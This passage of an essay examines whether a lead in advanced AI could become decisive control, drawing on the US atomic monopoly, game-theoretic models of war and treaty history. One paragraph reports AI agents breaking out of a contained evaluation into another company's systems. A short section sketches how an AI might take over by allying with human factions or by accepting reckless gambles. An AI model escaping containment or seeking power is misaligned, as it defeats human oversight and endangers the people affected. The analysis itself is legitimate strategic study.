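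New weapons could matter sooner. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its forces. Amadori and colleagues list other candidates, including coordinated drone swarms, missile defences built in robot factories and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. It is disputed whether such weapons could defeat nuclear forces, and an advantage that left a rival's nuclear forces intact would hardly be decisive.

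Pruet and colleagues give an example in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. To use that research to detect submarines, a navy would still have to build the sensors, test them at sea, lay them across an ocean and train people or machines to interpret the results. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and that an unprepared service would be unable to absorb the technology.

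Superior planning would need less equipment. Pruet and colleagues describe "trap" situations, in which a move looks good until one thinks several steps ahead. If only one side's AI can see that far ahead, that side can set traps its opponent cannot avoid. A modest difference in computing power could then produce a sudden difference in results, at least in fields such as logistics where moves can be modelled well.

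Cyber operations need the least industry, since an attacker with enough computing power can run many copies of the same program at once. In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what OpenAI had meant to be a contained evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

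An attack on a state would be much harder. The attacker would need a way into networks that may have no connection to the internet, detailed knowledge of unfamiliar equipment, and confidence that all the targeted systems would fail on the same day. It usually couldn't rehearse on the real target without being detected. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems. Even so, switching off a government's computers does not make its population obey, so the attacker would need some other way to gain control.

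### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose one project automates AI research in January and its nearest rival does so in May. If the leader's research runs ten times faster throughout those four months, it makes 40 months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival begins to accelerate. For comparison, 40 months before October 2026 was June 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

A lead of *L* months with an average speed-up of *m* equals *L* × *m* months of ordinary progress. A four-month lead therefore equals 12 months if the speed-up is threefold, and 22 months if it climbs steadily from one to ten, for an average of 5.5. Bottlenecks also limit *m*. If a fifth of the work consists of experiments that cannot be hurried, and everything else runs ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, and the same lead equals about 14 months.

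Espionage can remove most of the remaining gap. If the rival steals a copy of the leader's system that is one month old, the gap falls from 40 months of progress to 10. With a threefold speed-up, the gap after the theft is three months. Published research and employees who change jobs also narrow the gap, but more slowly.

People have long disagreed about how quickly a thief could use what it stole. Bostrom argued that a project that started just behind could still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence. In the comments under Grace's summary, a reader, Larks, asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another reader, Daniel Filan, answered that the code might suit different hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach would not overtake the leader's. Both delays seem more likely to last weeks than years.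 A lack of chips would limit how many copies the thief could run, and that problem would last longer.

The lead would also stop growing if the rival reached the same speed-up in May. The rival would then remain four calendar months behind, with 40 months of progress still between them. The gap would widen further only if the leader's research kept accelerating, which again depends on whether *s* exceeds *d*. Even with 40 months of extra research, the leader would not have 40 months' worth of extra factories.

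### The gaps in 2026

The United States is well ahead in computing power. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how effectively the chips that train and run AI work together, and China had 15 percent. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. China is stronger in people, since it trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented.

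The five-to-one American advantage in computing may not amount to preponderance, because no single actor holds it. Much of the computing belongs to companies that compete with each other, and a government that wanted to use it all for one purpose would first have to take charge of it. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how long that would take, a measure they call "Compute Mobilization Latency". They also leave open whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing would make scientific discoveries decisively faster.

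The companies are much closer together. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Public rankings don't show such a lead yet. On 7 September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 53 points on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. By 29 September, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58.

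Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were behind. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a gap of about 12 points (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). A gap in points does not convert directly into months. Public rankings also leave out systems that companies keep for their own use, and a company might prefer to keep a system that speeds up research.

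The evidence on self-sustaining acceleration is mixed. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible because so much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, although its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". But Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

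If AI were already accelerating its own development strongly, the pace of improvement should be rising. The best score on the Capabilities Index, kept by the research institute Epoch AI, rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since September 2024. This steady progress suggests that in 2026 AI research was still some distance from the tenfold speed-up in the example. It doesn't rule out a later explosion, and AI help may have kept the pace from falling as research gets harder.

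### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 16 July 1945, when it tested the first bomb, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. That monopoly is the closest thing in modern history to a test of whether a lead in a revolutionary weapon becomes control.

For most of that time the United States had very few nuclear weapons to threaten anyone with. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher figures.

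| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Both counts make the arsenal look stronger than it was. Through 1947 the United States had no assembled bombs, only components, according to a reply beneath *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)*, a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy. Bombers would have had to carry the weapons to their targets, and the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, created in 1946, struggled to work out how to use the few it had.

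Americans and others proposed ways to exploit the monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative at the United Nations, presented a plan to put atomic energy under international control. *Liminal 1946* (2013) describes his changes to an earlier draft, including a demand to settle the punishment for violations in advance. His plan would also have let the United States keep its small stockpile during the first stages. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Stalin saw that the United States and its allies could easily outvote him, and the plan collapsed.

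In the early years after the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that Washington could threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted world government or international control of atomic energy. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this conditional position from the view that the West should attack outright. The idea of striking first also influenced the American military's post-war planning, though Gentile notes that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never attacking first.

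The most famous calls to attack the Soviet Union came in 1950, after it had tested its own atomic bomb, so the American monopoly was over before the public argument about using it had really started. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke of "a war of aggression for peace", and Major General Orvil Anderson offered to destroy the Soviet Union's five atomic sites within a week. The Air Force suspended him. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for attacking, which was that American superiority would never again be as great.

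Truman's government never made the threat that Russell wanted, and the threat probably would not have worked. The Soviet Union had lost a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and still won the war. A few atomic bombs on its cities would have killed enormous numbers of people without stopping the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly on atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied the city by air and avoided a fight.

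The American arsenal grew quickly afterwards, to 1,703 weapons by 1954 on the official count, when the Soviet Union had far fewer. This superiority didn't give the United States control either. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. That is a broad claim about private beliefs, but it fits how presidents behaved.

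### How far the comparison carries

The end of the American nuclear monopoly is the part of its history that most resembles AI. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told the Senate in late 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953, but it came in August 1949. Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the people with the most access to secret information tended to overestimate the time by the most. Groves knew that his organisation controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful. Soviet agents had also penetrated the American project, and Stalin could force an impoverished economy to put the bomb first.

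The uranium monopoly slowed the Soviets significantly, but not for as long as Groves expected. That should make a government that relies on its control of advanced chips uncomfortable. Gordin also points out that the forecasters of the 1940s had an easier task than anyone forecasting AGI, since they had one rival to watch and already knew how to build the weapon.

Other parts of the comparison fail. A bomb doesn't help to design the next bomb, so the monopoly can't show what a lead in a self-improving technology would bring. Software is also much quicker to copy than plutonium is to produce, so if an AI system were itself the weapon, its owner might deploy thousands of copies in the time it took the United States to make a handful of bombs. A thief would need only enough suitable computers to run a stolen AI model, whereas the Soviet Union needed years of industrial work to use the information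 its spies brought home.

The bomb was also of little use for ruling a country. It could destroy cities, but an occupation would have taken armies that the United States no longer had. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove this limit once there were enough robots. Hernán Cortés began his conquest of the Aztec empire with only a few hundred Spaniards, but disease and many local allies helped him. In the discussion under Grace's summary, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI would also have allies and might win by advising one side in a human war.

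Whoever made the decision might also be less cautious than Truman. Few governments would risk everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that many of people's reasons for avoiding such gambles would not apply to an artificial system. An AI that cared only about the expected size of its winnings would take the bet at any odds better than even.

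## Why promises between equals fail when power shifts

A lead in AI could undermine an agreement between two equal states long before it gave either of them control. The state that expects to fall behind has little reason to trust the other's promises, and may attack while it still can. This can happen even if neither government is greedy or mistaken. But political scientists who study this commitment problem have found that many shifts in power are too small or too slow to cause a war.

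### The argument, premise by premise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states that know war is destructive don't agree on a settlement beforehand. If war destroys anything at all, it leaves less to divide, so some settlement would be better for both sides than fighting. This assumes that the two sides can divide what they are disputing, and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries' survival. Fearon thinks divisibility is rarely the obstacle, since states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

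Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if two states can't divide a throne or a holy city, they could draw lots for it, and both would do better than if they fought a war with the same odds. But the loser of the draw could still go to war, because no court can make it accept the result. This lack of an enforcer is the argument's second premise. The third is that a state whose power is growing will want a larger share once it can get one, and the fourth is that its rival can foresee this.

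Fearon also argues that rational states can go to war because their leaders hide their strength or bluff about their resolve, and so misjudge each other. The commitment problem doesn't require deception or misjudgment. Two governments can understand each other's aims perfectly and still be unable to make a deal that lasts.

### Breach and preventive attack

An agreement can fail after power shifts, when the rising state breaks its promise or announces new terms. It can also fail earlier, if the declining state expects a breach and attacks before anyone has broken the agreement. Expecting a breach doesn't always justify an attack, though, since a government may prefer worse terms later to a war now.

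Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger more than it fears a future invasion. He reads the war that followed Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 as an effort to keep Iraq from gaining enough of the world's oil to have leverage over countries that depended on that oil. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States.

Fearon finds the same fear in Germany in 1914, where leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but such a promise would have been worth little once its army was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

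### A worked example

Suppose A and B share a benefit worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war would take the whole stream, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. Each now has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each. An equal split is worth 5 to each, so both prefer it to war.

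Next year A's chance of winning will fall to *p* and stay there. War will then be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1 to B. The equal split gives B 5, so B gains by going to war if *p* is below 0.4. If A's chance falls only from 50 to 45 percent, B would gain less from its better odds than it would lose by fighting.

A has to decide this year whether to fight or wait. War now is worth 4 to A. To prevent it, B can give A all of this year's benefit, which is 1. B can also promise A a share of later benefits, but A won't believe a promise that leaves B with less than B could get by fighting. The most A can expect from next year onwards is therefore 10 − (9 − 10*p*), or 1 + 10*p*. Since that is a year away, it is worth 0.9 × (1 + 10*p*) = 0.9 + 9*p* today. With this year's benefit added, the best credible peace is worth 1.9 + 9*p* to A. A prefers war if this is less than 4, which is true when *p* is below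 about 0.23.

| A's chance of winning next year | Value of war to B next year | Most B would credibly leave A from next year | Best credible peace for A, valued today | A's better choice now (war is worth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 4.6 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 7 | 3 | 3.7 | War |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 2.8 | War |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.9 | War |

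If *p* is between 0.23 and 0.4, the equal split won't last, but the two sides can still avoid war. At 0.25, for instance, B would have to give A at least 0.85 of this year's benefit, then leave A as much as B could credibly promise afterwards. A would be much poorer than under the equal split, but no worse off than if it had fought.

Powell gives a general condition that produces the same threshold. War follows when what the rising side could seize later, discounted to today, exceeds what it could seize now by more than the war would waste. Here the war would waste 2, and B, the rising side, could get 4 by fighting now or 9 − 10*p* by fighting next year. The condition is therefore 0.9(9 − 10*p*) − 4 > 2, which holds when *p* is below 0.23.

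B loses from A's preventive attack too. If *p* is going to be 0, B would give A 4.5 out of the 10 to avoid a war now, but it can credibly offer only 1.9. It can't make up the difference this year because it has only this year's benefit to hand over. In a later essay, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that access to capital markets or foreign aid could ease this shortage. But a lender would face the same commitment problem, because it would need some way to make B repay once B was stronger.

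### How the costs of war change the result

If war costs each side 5, B has no reason to fight over the equal split however far power shifts. Even if B were certain to win, war would be worth 10 − 5 = 5 to it, no more than it already has. A has no reason to attack early either, since war now would be worth nothing to it. Any cost above about 2.1 for each side is enough to rule out A's preventive attack, but the equal split survives every possible shift only if the cost is at least 5. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious source of costs this high.

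However, B might take A's half without fighting and leave A to decide whether to start a war. A would have no chance of winning and would bear a cost of 5, so it would do better to give in. A high cost of war therefore protects the split only if B believes A might fight anyway.

The opposite case matters most for a single controller. If *p* is 0 and A can no longer hurt B, war is worth the full 10 to B, so B can take everything and leaves A something only if it chooses to. The best credible peace is then worth 1 to A, so A should attack this year if its losses from war would be less than 4. But if those losses would be 5, A does better to wait, collect 1 and then lose everything. A state could therefore foresee its own subjection and still have no better choice than to wait.

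The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. It claims that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. There is reason to be careful with this claim, because in a full-scale war between nuclear-armed states today, the declining side might lose more than it could hope to save. A more limited attack, with smaller losses, would be easier to justify.

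The example also assumes, generously, that B would offer A as much as it credibly could. In Fearon's version, B leaves A only what A could get by fighting, which is 10*p* − 1. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9(10*p* − 1), or 0.1 + 9*p*, and A attacks if *p* is below about 0.43, so a fall in *p* from 50 to 40 percent is enough to cause a war. A's decision may therefore depend heavily on how hard it expects B to bargain, which it can only guess.

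### First strikes and the cost of staying armed

An advantage to striking first can cause the same problem even if neither side's underlying strength changes. Suppose attacking first adds *f* to a side's chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 4 + 10*f* to either side, and each would need at least that much to stay at peace. Together they would need 8 + 20*f*, but they have only 10 to share. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 percent to more than 60 percent, no division will satisfy both. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

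Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace. The European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and make other disagreements more dangerous.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. In the example, peace costs nothing, but real states have to pay for the forces that deter an attack. If each side had to spend more than about 0.11 a year on defence, a little over a fifth of its share, an even gamble on getting rid of the rival for good would look better than the equal split. President Eisenhower worried in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government".

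### Bargaining over power itself

If B's growing strength is the problem, the two sides could negotiate over it. B might accept limits that keep A's chance of winning above 0.4, and then B would have no reason to go to war over the equal split. Chadefaux (2011) makes this argument in reply to Powell in *Bargaining over power*. In his model, states can trade both the benefits they are dividing and the things that determine who would win a war. If they can trade these freely, war never happens, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

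States have sometimes behaved this way. In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to about two-thirds of the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking an attack. After Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, the partition of Poland gave Austria Polish territory to restore the balance, though Poland had not agreed to it. Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than the record shows, because states that expect a build-up to cause trouble may never begin one.

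Chadefaux's own list of exceptions is long, and several would apply to AI. States can count and move chips, but they can't hand back what their researchers have learned. Chadefaux answers that intangible assets such as knowledge and morale matter mainly in combination with material ones. This seems fair for AI as long as training and running the best systems takes many chips. If better methods sharply reduced that number, limits on chips would be less reassuring.

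A more serious difficulty is that a source of power can also be a benefit in itself. Chadefaux's example is economic growth, which China might refuse to slow merely to reassure its neighbours. AI that could automate research and production would be even harder to give up, because a government would lose new medicines and higher incomes as well as the military advantage. In his model, war is possible when benefits are also a source of power, the growth is fast, and the rising state cares less about the future than its rival does.

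Sudden shifts in power can also lead to war. If power changes gradually as one side makes concessions, the two sides can keep adjusting the terms and never fight. But a single step, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, might change the odds sharply. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing, one side's chance of winning would have to jump by at least 25 percentage points to have this effect. He considers jumps of this size less plausible than small ones in disputes over territory. An AI system that suddenly learned to disable an opponent's defences could produce such a jump, but nobody knows whether AI progress will include steps like this.

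Other countries also complicate the bargain, because a state that weakens itself to reassure one rival becomes weaker against everyone else. If the United States and China agreed to slow their AI work, both would become more exposed to a third state or a company that had not signed. Domestic opposition can also threaten an agreement. In 1930 a would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, after he had accepted limits on the navy that many nationalists and army officers regarded as treason. Even a leader who overcomes such opposition can't guarantee what a successor will do.

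Chadefaux shows that a large shift in power is not enough by itself to cause a war between two states. But he assumes that the states can slow, share or reverse the shift, which may not be possible with AI.

### Uncertain and hidden shifts

Now suppose A is unsure what will happen next year. There is a chance *q* that its odds fall to 0, and otherwise they stay at 0.5. The most A could keep from next year onwards would be 1 in the bad case and 6 in the good one. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9(6 − 5*q*), or 6.4 − 4.5*q*, and A attacks only if *q* is above about 53 percent. If A expects B to bargain as hard as it can, waiting is worth 4.6 − 3.6*q*, and A attacks if *q* is above about 17 percent. The same suspicion about a rival's laboratory could therefore justify waiting or attacking, depending on how hard A expects the rival to bargain later.

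*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make. If a government's rival can see everything, the threat of a preventive attack deters the investment, so there is no shift in power and no war. If the government can keep the investment secret, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that any such project exists.

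The result makes inspection look valuable, but only to a government that expects to be attacked if it cheats. It also suggests that the dangerous period for AI would come when rivals could no longer tell what a laboratory had achieved. A new data centre is hard to hide from satellites, but a better training method may leave no trace outside the building. Companies also build commercial AI mainly to make money, so the threat of an attack may not deter investment in it as it would deter a secret bomb programme.

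A rising state might also have no quarrel with its rival. *Hedging for Better Bets* studies declining states that don't know whether the riser is hostile. An aggressive riser has an incentive to act friendly until it is strong, so friendly behaviour is hard to trust. The article proposes that the declining state adopt limited containment, short of war. An aggressive riser then gains less by pretending, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state has no reason to attack even when the shift in power is large.

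This is more encouraging than the worked example, where A and B want the same thing and both know it. But I think it helps less when the shift in power could be total and permanent. Cooperation today is evidence about the present government's aims under present conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about what a different government would do ten years later, when nobody could make it reconsider.

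### Reputation and repeated dealings

People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their promises without a court, because cheating once would lose them later cooperation. States are in a similar position, since a government that breaks one treaty may find others reluctant to sign the next.

This kind of enforcement can restrain even a state that is sure to win a war. Suppose B is certain to win next year, but its trade with other states is worth *r* a year to it. If they would all stop trading with B after it attacked A, B would lose 10*r* in total. War would then be worth 9 − 10*r* to B instead of 9, so B would keep to the equal split if *r* were above 0.4.

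But *r* is only as large as B's need for other people. If AI and robots let B make at home everything it now imports, other states would have little to withhold. B might also be strong enough to force them to keep trading. Even before B reaches that point, other states would have to be willing to give up their own trade with B for A's sake, and some might prefer to stay on good terms with the likely winner.

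Repeated dealings between A and B are weaker still, because they depend on A surviving to retaliate. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However much both care about the future, repetition can't produce cooperation if one successful betrayal permanently eliminates the victim.

Reputation can also matter to the weaker side. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens may fight losing wars to show that they are hard to subjugate. This makes sense if there will be later disputes in which others remember how they fought. A population under a single controller might never get a chance to use the reputation it earned by resisting.

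The best argument that reputation would still restrain a very powerful actor is that the actor may not be sure its power will last. The Melians appealed to this uncertainty when they warned Athens. An actor that saw even a modest chance of needing partners again would have some reason to treat people decently. The strength of that reason would depend on the actor's own estimate of that chance, which success would tend to lower.

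### The evidence for the argument

The algebra shows that a commitment problem could cause a war between rational states, but it is harder to establish whether this happens often. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* points out that nations rise and fall all the time and that large shifts do not always lead to war. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts war only when the shift is large compared with the losses that fighting would cause. But researchers can rarely measure either quantity well enough to test that prediction on a particular war.

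In his later essay, Powell admits that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that states can often offset a loss of relative power by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics. One study of state governments supported the idea that a party that expects to lose the legislature gives the governor more power to block changes to its policies. Another found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on agencies when they thought their control was temporary. These findings fit the logic well, but losing an election is very different from losing a war, and Powell thinks the findings have limited relevance where institutions are weak.

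Civil wars are a closer comparison. About a quarter last ten years or more. By then the two sides should know each other's strength fairly well, so bluffing and misjudgment don't explain well why they keep fighting. A study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars found that they tended to end when foreign support for one side changed, which is at least consistent with the idea that shifts in power matter. Powell still calls the importance of shifting power an open question.

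The worked example simplifies in ways that could change the answer. It treats each state as a single person, although leaders and citizens may want different things. Powell shows that a faction in power might choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in office. The example also leaves out moral limits on what a government would do to a helpless neighbour and assumes every war ends with one side taking everything.

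The model also has only two players. With three, one state changing sides could shift the balance of power as much as a new weapon could, and within a day. But a third state might equally join A against a rising B and keep A's chance of winning high enough to keep B from breaking its promise.

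## Treaties before and after a shift in power

The bargaining model implies that a treaty between equals becomes unsafe once one side could do better without it. If this happens often, history should contain many treaties that one party dropped after pulling ahead. There are some clear cases, and the harshest come from the United States' dealings with Native American nations. But two of the best-known nuclear treaties ended while the parties were still roughly equal, and the weaker side left one naval treaty.

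A treaty's collapse is by itself weak evidence that sides leave treaties after gaining power. It supports that claim only if power shifted after the signing and the side that gained power was the one that left. Even then, that side may have left for another reason.

| Treaty | Balance at signing | Balance at the end | Who ended it | Reason given | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
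| Medicine Lodge, 1867 | US stronger, but frontier wars were costly | US overwhelmingly stronger | US Congress, 1900 | A later agreement to sell, and Congress's duty to manage tribal land | US law lets Congress override any treaty |
| Fort Laramie, 1868 | Lakota able to hold their own territory | US far stronger | US Congress, 1877 | War with some Sioux bands, and an agreement to sell | Discovery of gold |
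| Washington Naval, 1922 | US richer, Japan secure in its own waters | Japan stronger at sea, US still far richer | Japan, 1936 | The limits were unequal | Rise of hardliners in Japan |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM), 1972 | Nuclear parity | US far ahead except in nuclear retaliation | US, 2002 | Missiles from hostile smaller states, and terrorism | The reason given was true |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1987 | Nuclear parity | Nuclear parity | US, 2019 | Russian cheating | China's missiles |
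| New START, 2010 | Nuclear parity | Nuclear parity, with China growing | Expired, 2026 | US: China was left out. Russia: US wanted a free hand | War in Ukraine |

### Leaving a treaty lawfully

In the last four cases, no state had to break the treaty to leave it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies most of the rules on leaving. Its basic rule, *pacta sunt servanda*, is that parties must keep their treaties in good faith. A state can leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. If one side seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other can suspend or end it.

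Nuclear treaties usually have generous exit clauses. Under the ABM and INF treaties, either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has a similar clause but requires only three months' notice. The departing state has to explain what the events were, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough. A government that has gained power and no longer finds such a treaty useful can therefore leave legally instead of cheating, and a count of violations alone would not include its departure.

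The Convention also has a narrow rule, which lawyers call *rebus sic stantibus*, that lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can use it only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. The rule doesn't apply to treaties that fix boundaries, or to a state whose own breach produced the change. After the fall of communism, Hungary used it to try to get out of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia about damming the Danube. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997.

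A shift in power would rarely qualify, because a state that has become much stronger can still do everything it promised, and only its reasons for doing so have changed. The requirement that nobody foresaw the change would be a particular obstacle with AI, because a government that signed an AI treaty today could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen the possibility of a decisive lead.

### The Black Hills

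Colonising powers made treaties with Native nations partly because they lacked the strength to conquer them, according to Plains Humanities, a reference site at the University of Nebraska. After 1812 the population balance shifted towards the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land. The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, were an exception for a while. From 1866 they and their allies fought the US Army over the Bozeman Trail, a road to the Montana goldfields, and in 1868 the United States agreed to abandon its forts there. Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* describes the resulting Fort Laramie treaty as "negotiated from a position of strength".

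The United States pledged to reserve a large territory, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. No later sale would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980) recounts. This rule protected the Sioux against a deal between the government and a minority of the tribe, the kind of deal through which the Cherokee had lost their land in the 1830s.

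The two sides were equal only locally. The United States had nearly 40 million people and the Sioux a few tens of thousands. But the U.S. Army was small and had to occupy the defeated South, and the Bozeman Trail was not worth the resources needed to hold it.

In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills, and miners poured in. The government tried to buy the land, and when the Sioux refused, it stopped keeping the miners out. War followed in 1876. The Lakota and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn, but they could not feed themselves through a long campaign. Congress then cut off the rations it owed the Sioux and refused to resume them until they gave up the Hills. Federal commissioners collected signatures from about 10 percent of the adult men, far short of the three-quarters that the 1868 treaty required, and in 1877 Congress took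 the land anyway.

Gold is the obvious rival explanation, because it greatly increased what the United States stood to gain by breaking its promise (*G* in the earlier formula). But the Bozeman Trail had also led to gold, and the United States gave it up in 1868 because the Lakota made it too hard to hold. By 1876 the bison herds that fed the Lakota were shrinking, and railways could bring troops and supplies much closer, so the loss that the Lakota could impose, *L*, had fallen. Gold probably explains the timing of the seizure, but the United States was able to carry it out because the Lakota had lost power.

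### When Congress stopped making treaties

Congress had already declared in 1871 that it would no longer recognise any Native nation as an independent power that could make treaties. It agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties that the United States had ratified since 1778, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Congress ended treaty-making partly because the House of Representatives, which had to fund treaties that only the president and Senate had approved, wanted a say.

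The promise to honour the old treaties proved weak. The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 gave the Kiowa and Comanche the same three-quarters rule that the Sioux had. In 1900 Congress approved the sale of much of their reservation under a disputed agreement. The Kiowa said that too few men had signed it and that officials had obtained it by fraud. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). It held that "the power exists to abrogate the provisions of an Indian treaty," although it presumed that Congress would use this power only when circumstances justified it.

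The ruling may have an explanation other than power. The Court pointed out that Congress could also pass laws that conflicted with treaties with foreign nations, and it cited a case in which Congress had done so to keep out Chinese workers. In American law, the Kiowa were not obviously worse off than a foreign state. But Britain could have answered a broken treaty with tariffs or warships, while the Kiowa had no remedy left after the ruling. Their landholdings fell by more than 90 percent between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*. In 1955 a federal commission awarded them and two other nations $2 million for land taken illegally.

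Two treaties are too few to show whether the law or the balance of power mattered more. The political scientist Arthur Spirling tested this on nearly all US treaties with American Indians. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) describes how he collected about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911, used software to measure how similar their wording was, and used well-known historical examples to place each one on a scale from mild to harsh. The original article, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), reports that this single scale captures the main differences among the texts and reflects how much land and other resources each nation had to give up.

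Spirling found that the terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the Native nations weaker. He found little sign of a change after 1871, when the House gained its say, although the terms should have changed then if legal procedure had been decisive. He concludes that particular institutional arrangements make little difference to a weaker party faced with overwhelming power.

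Two other changes also fit the timing. After the War of 1812, Britain stopped backing Native nations against the United States, so they lost an ally as well as numbers. Demand for cotton land also rose sharply in those years. Both changes help to explain what happened in the 1820s, though losing an ally is itself a loss of power.

Spirling's data describe the terms that nations signed, not whether the United States kept them. They therefore tell us more about how unequal power affects new treaties than about whether stronger states break old ones. The difference may matter little to the weaker side, because a state that has pulled ahead can avoid formally breaking an old treaty and still demand a worse one to replace it.

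### Japan and the naval limits

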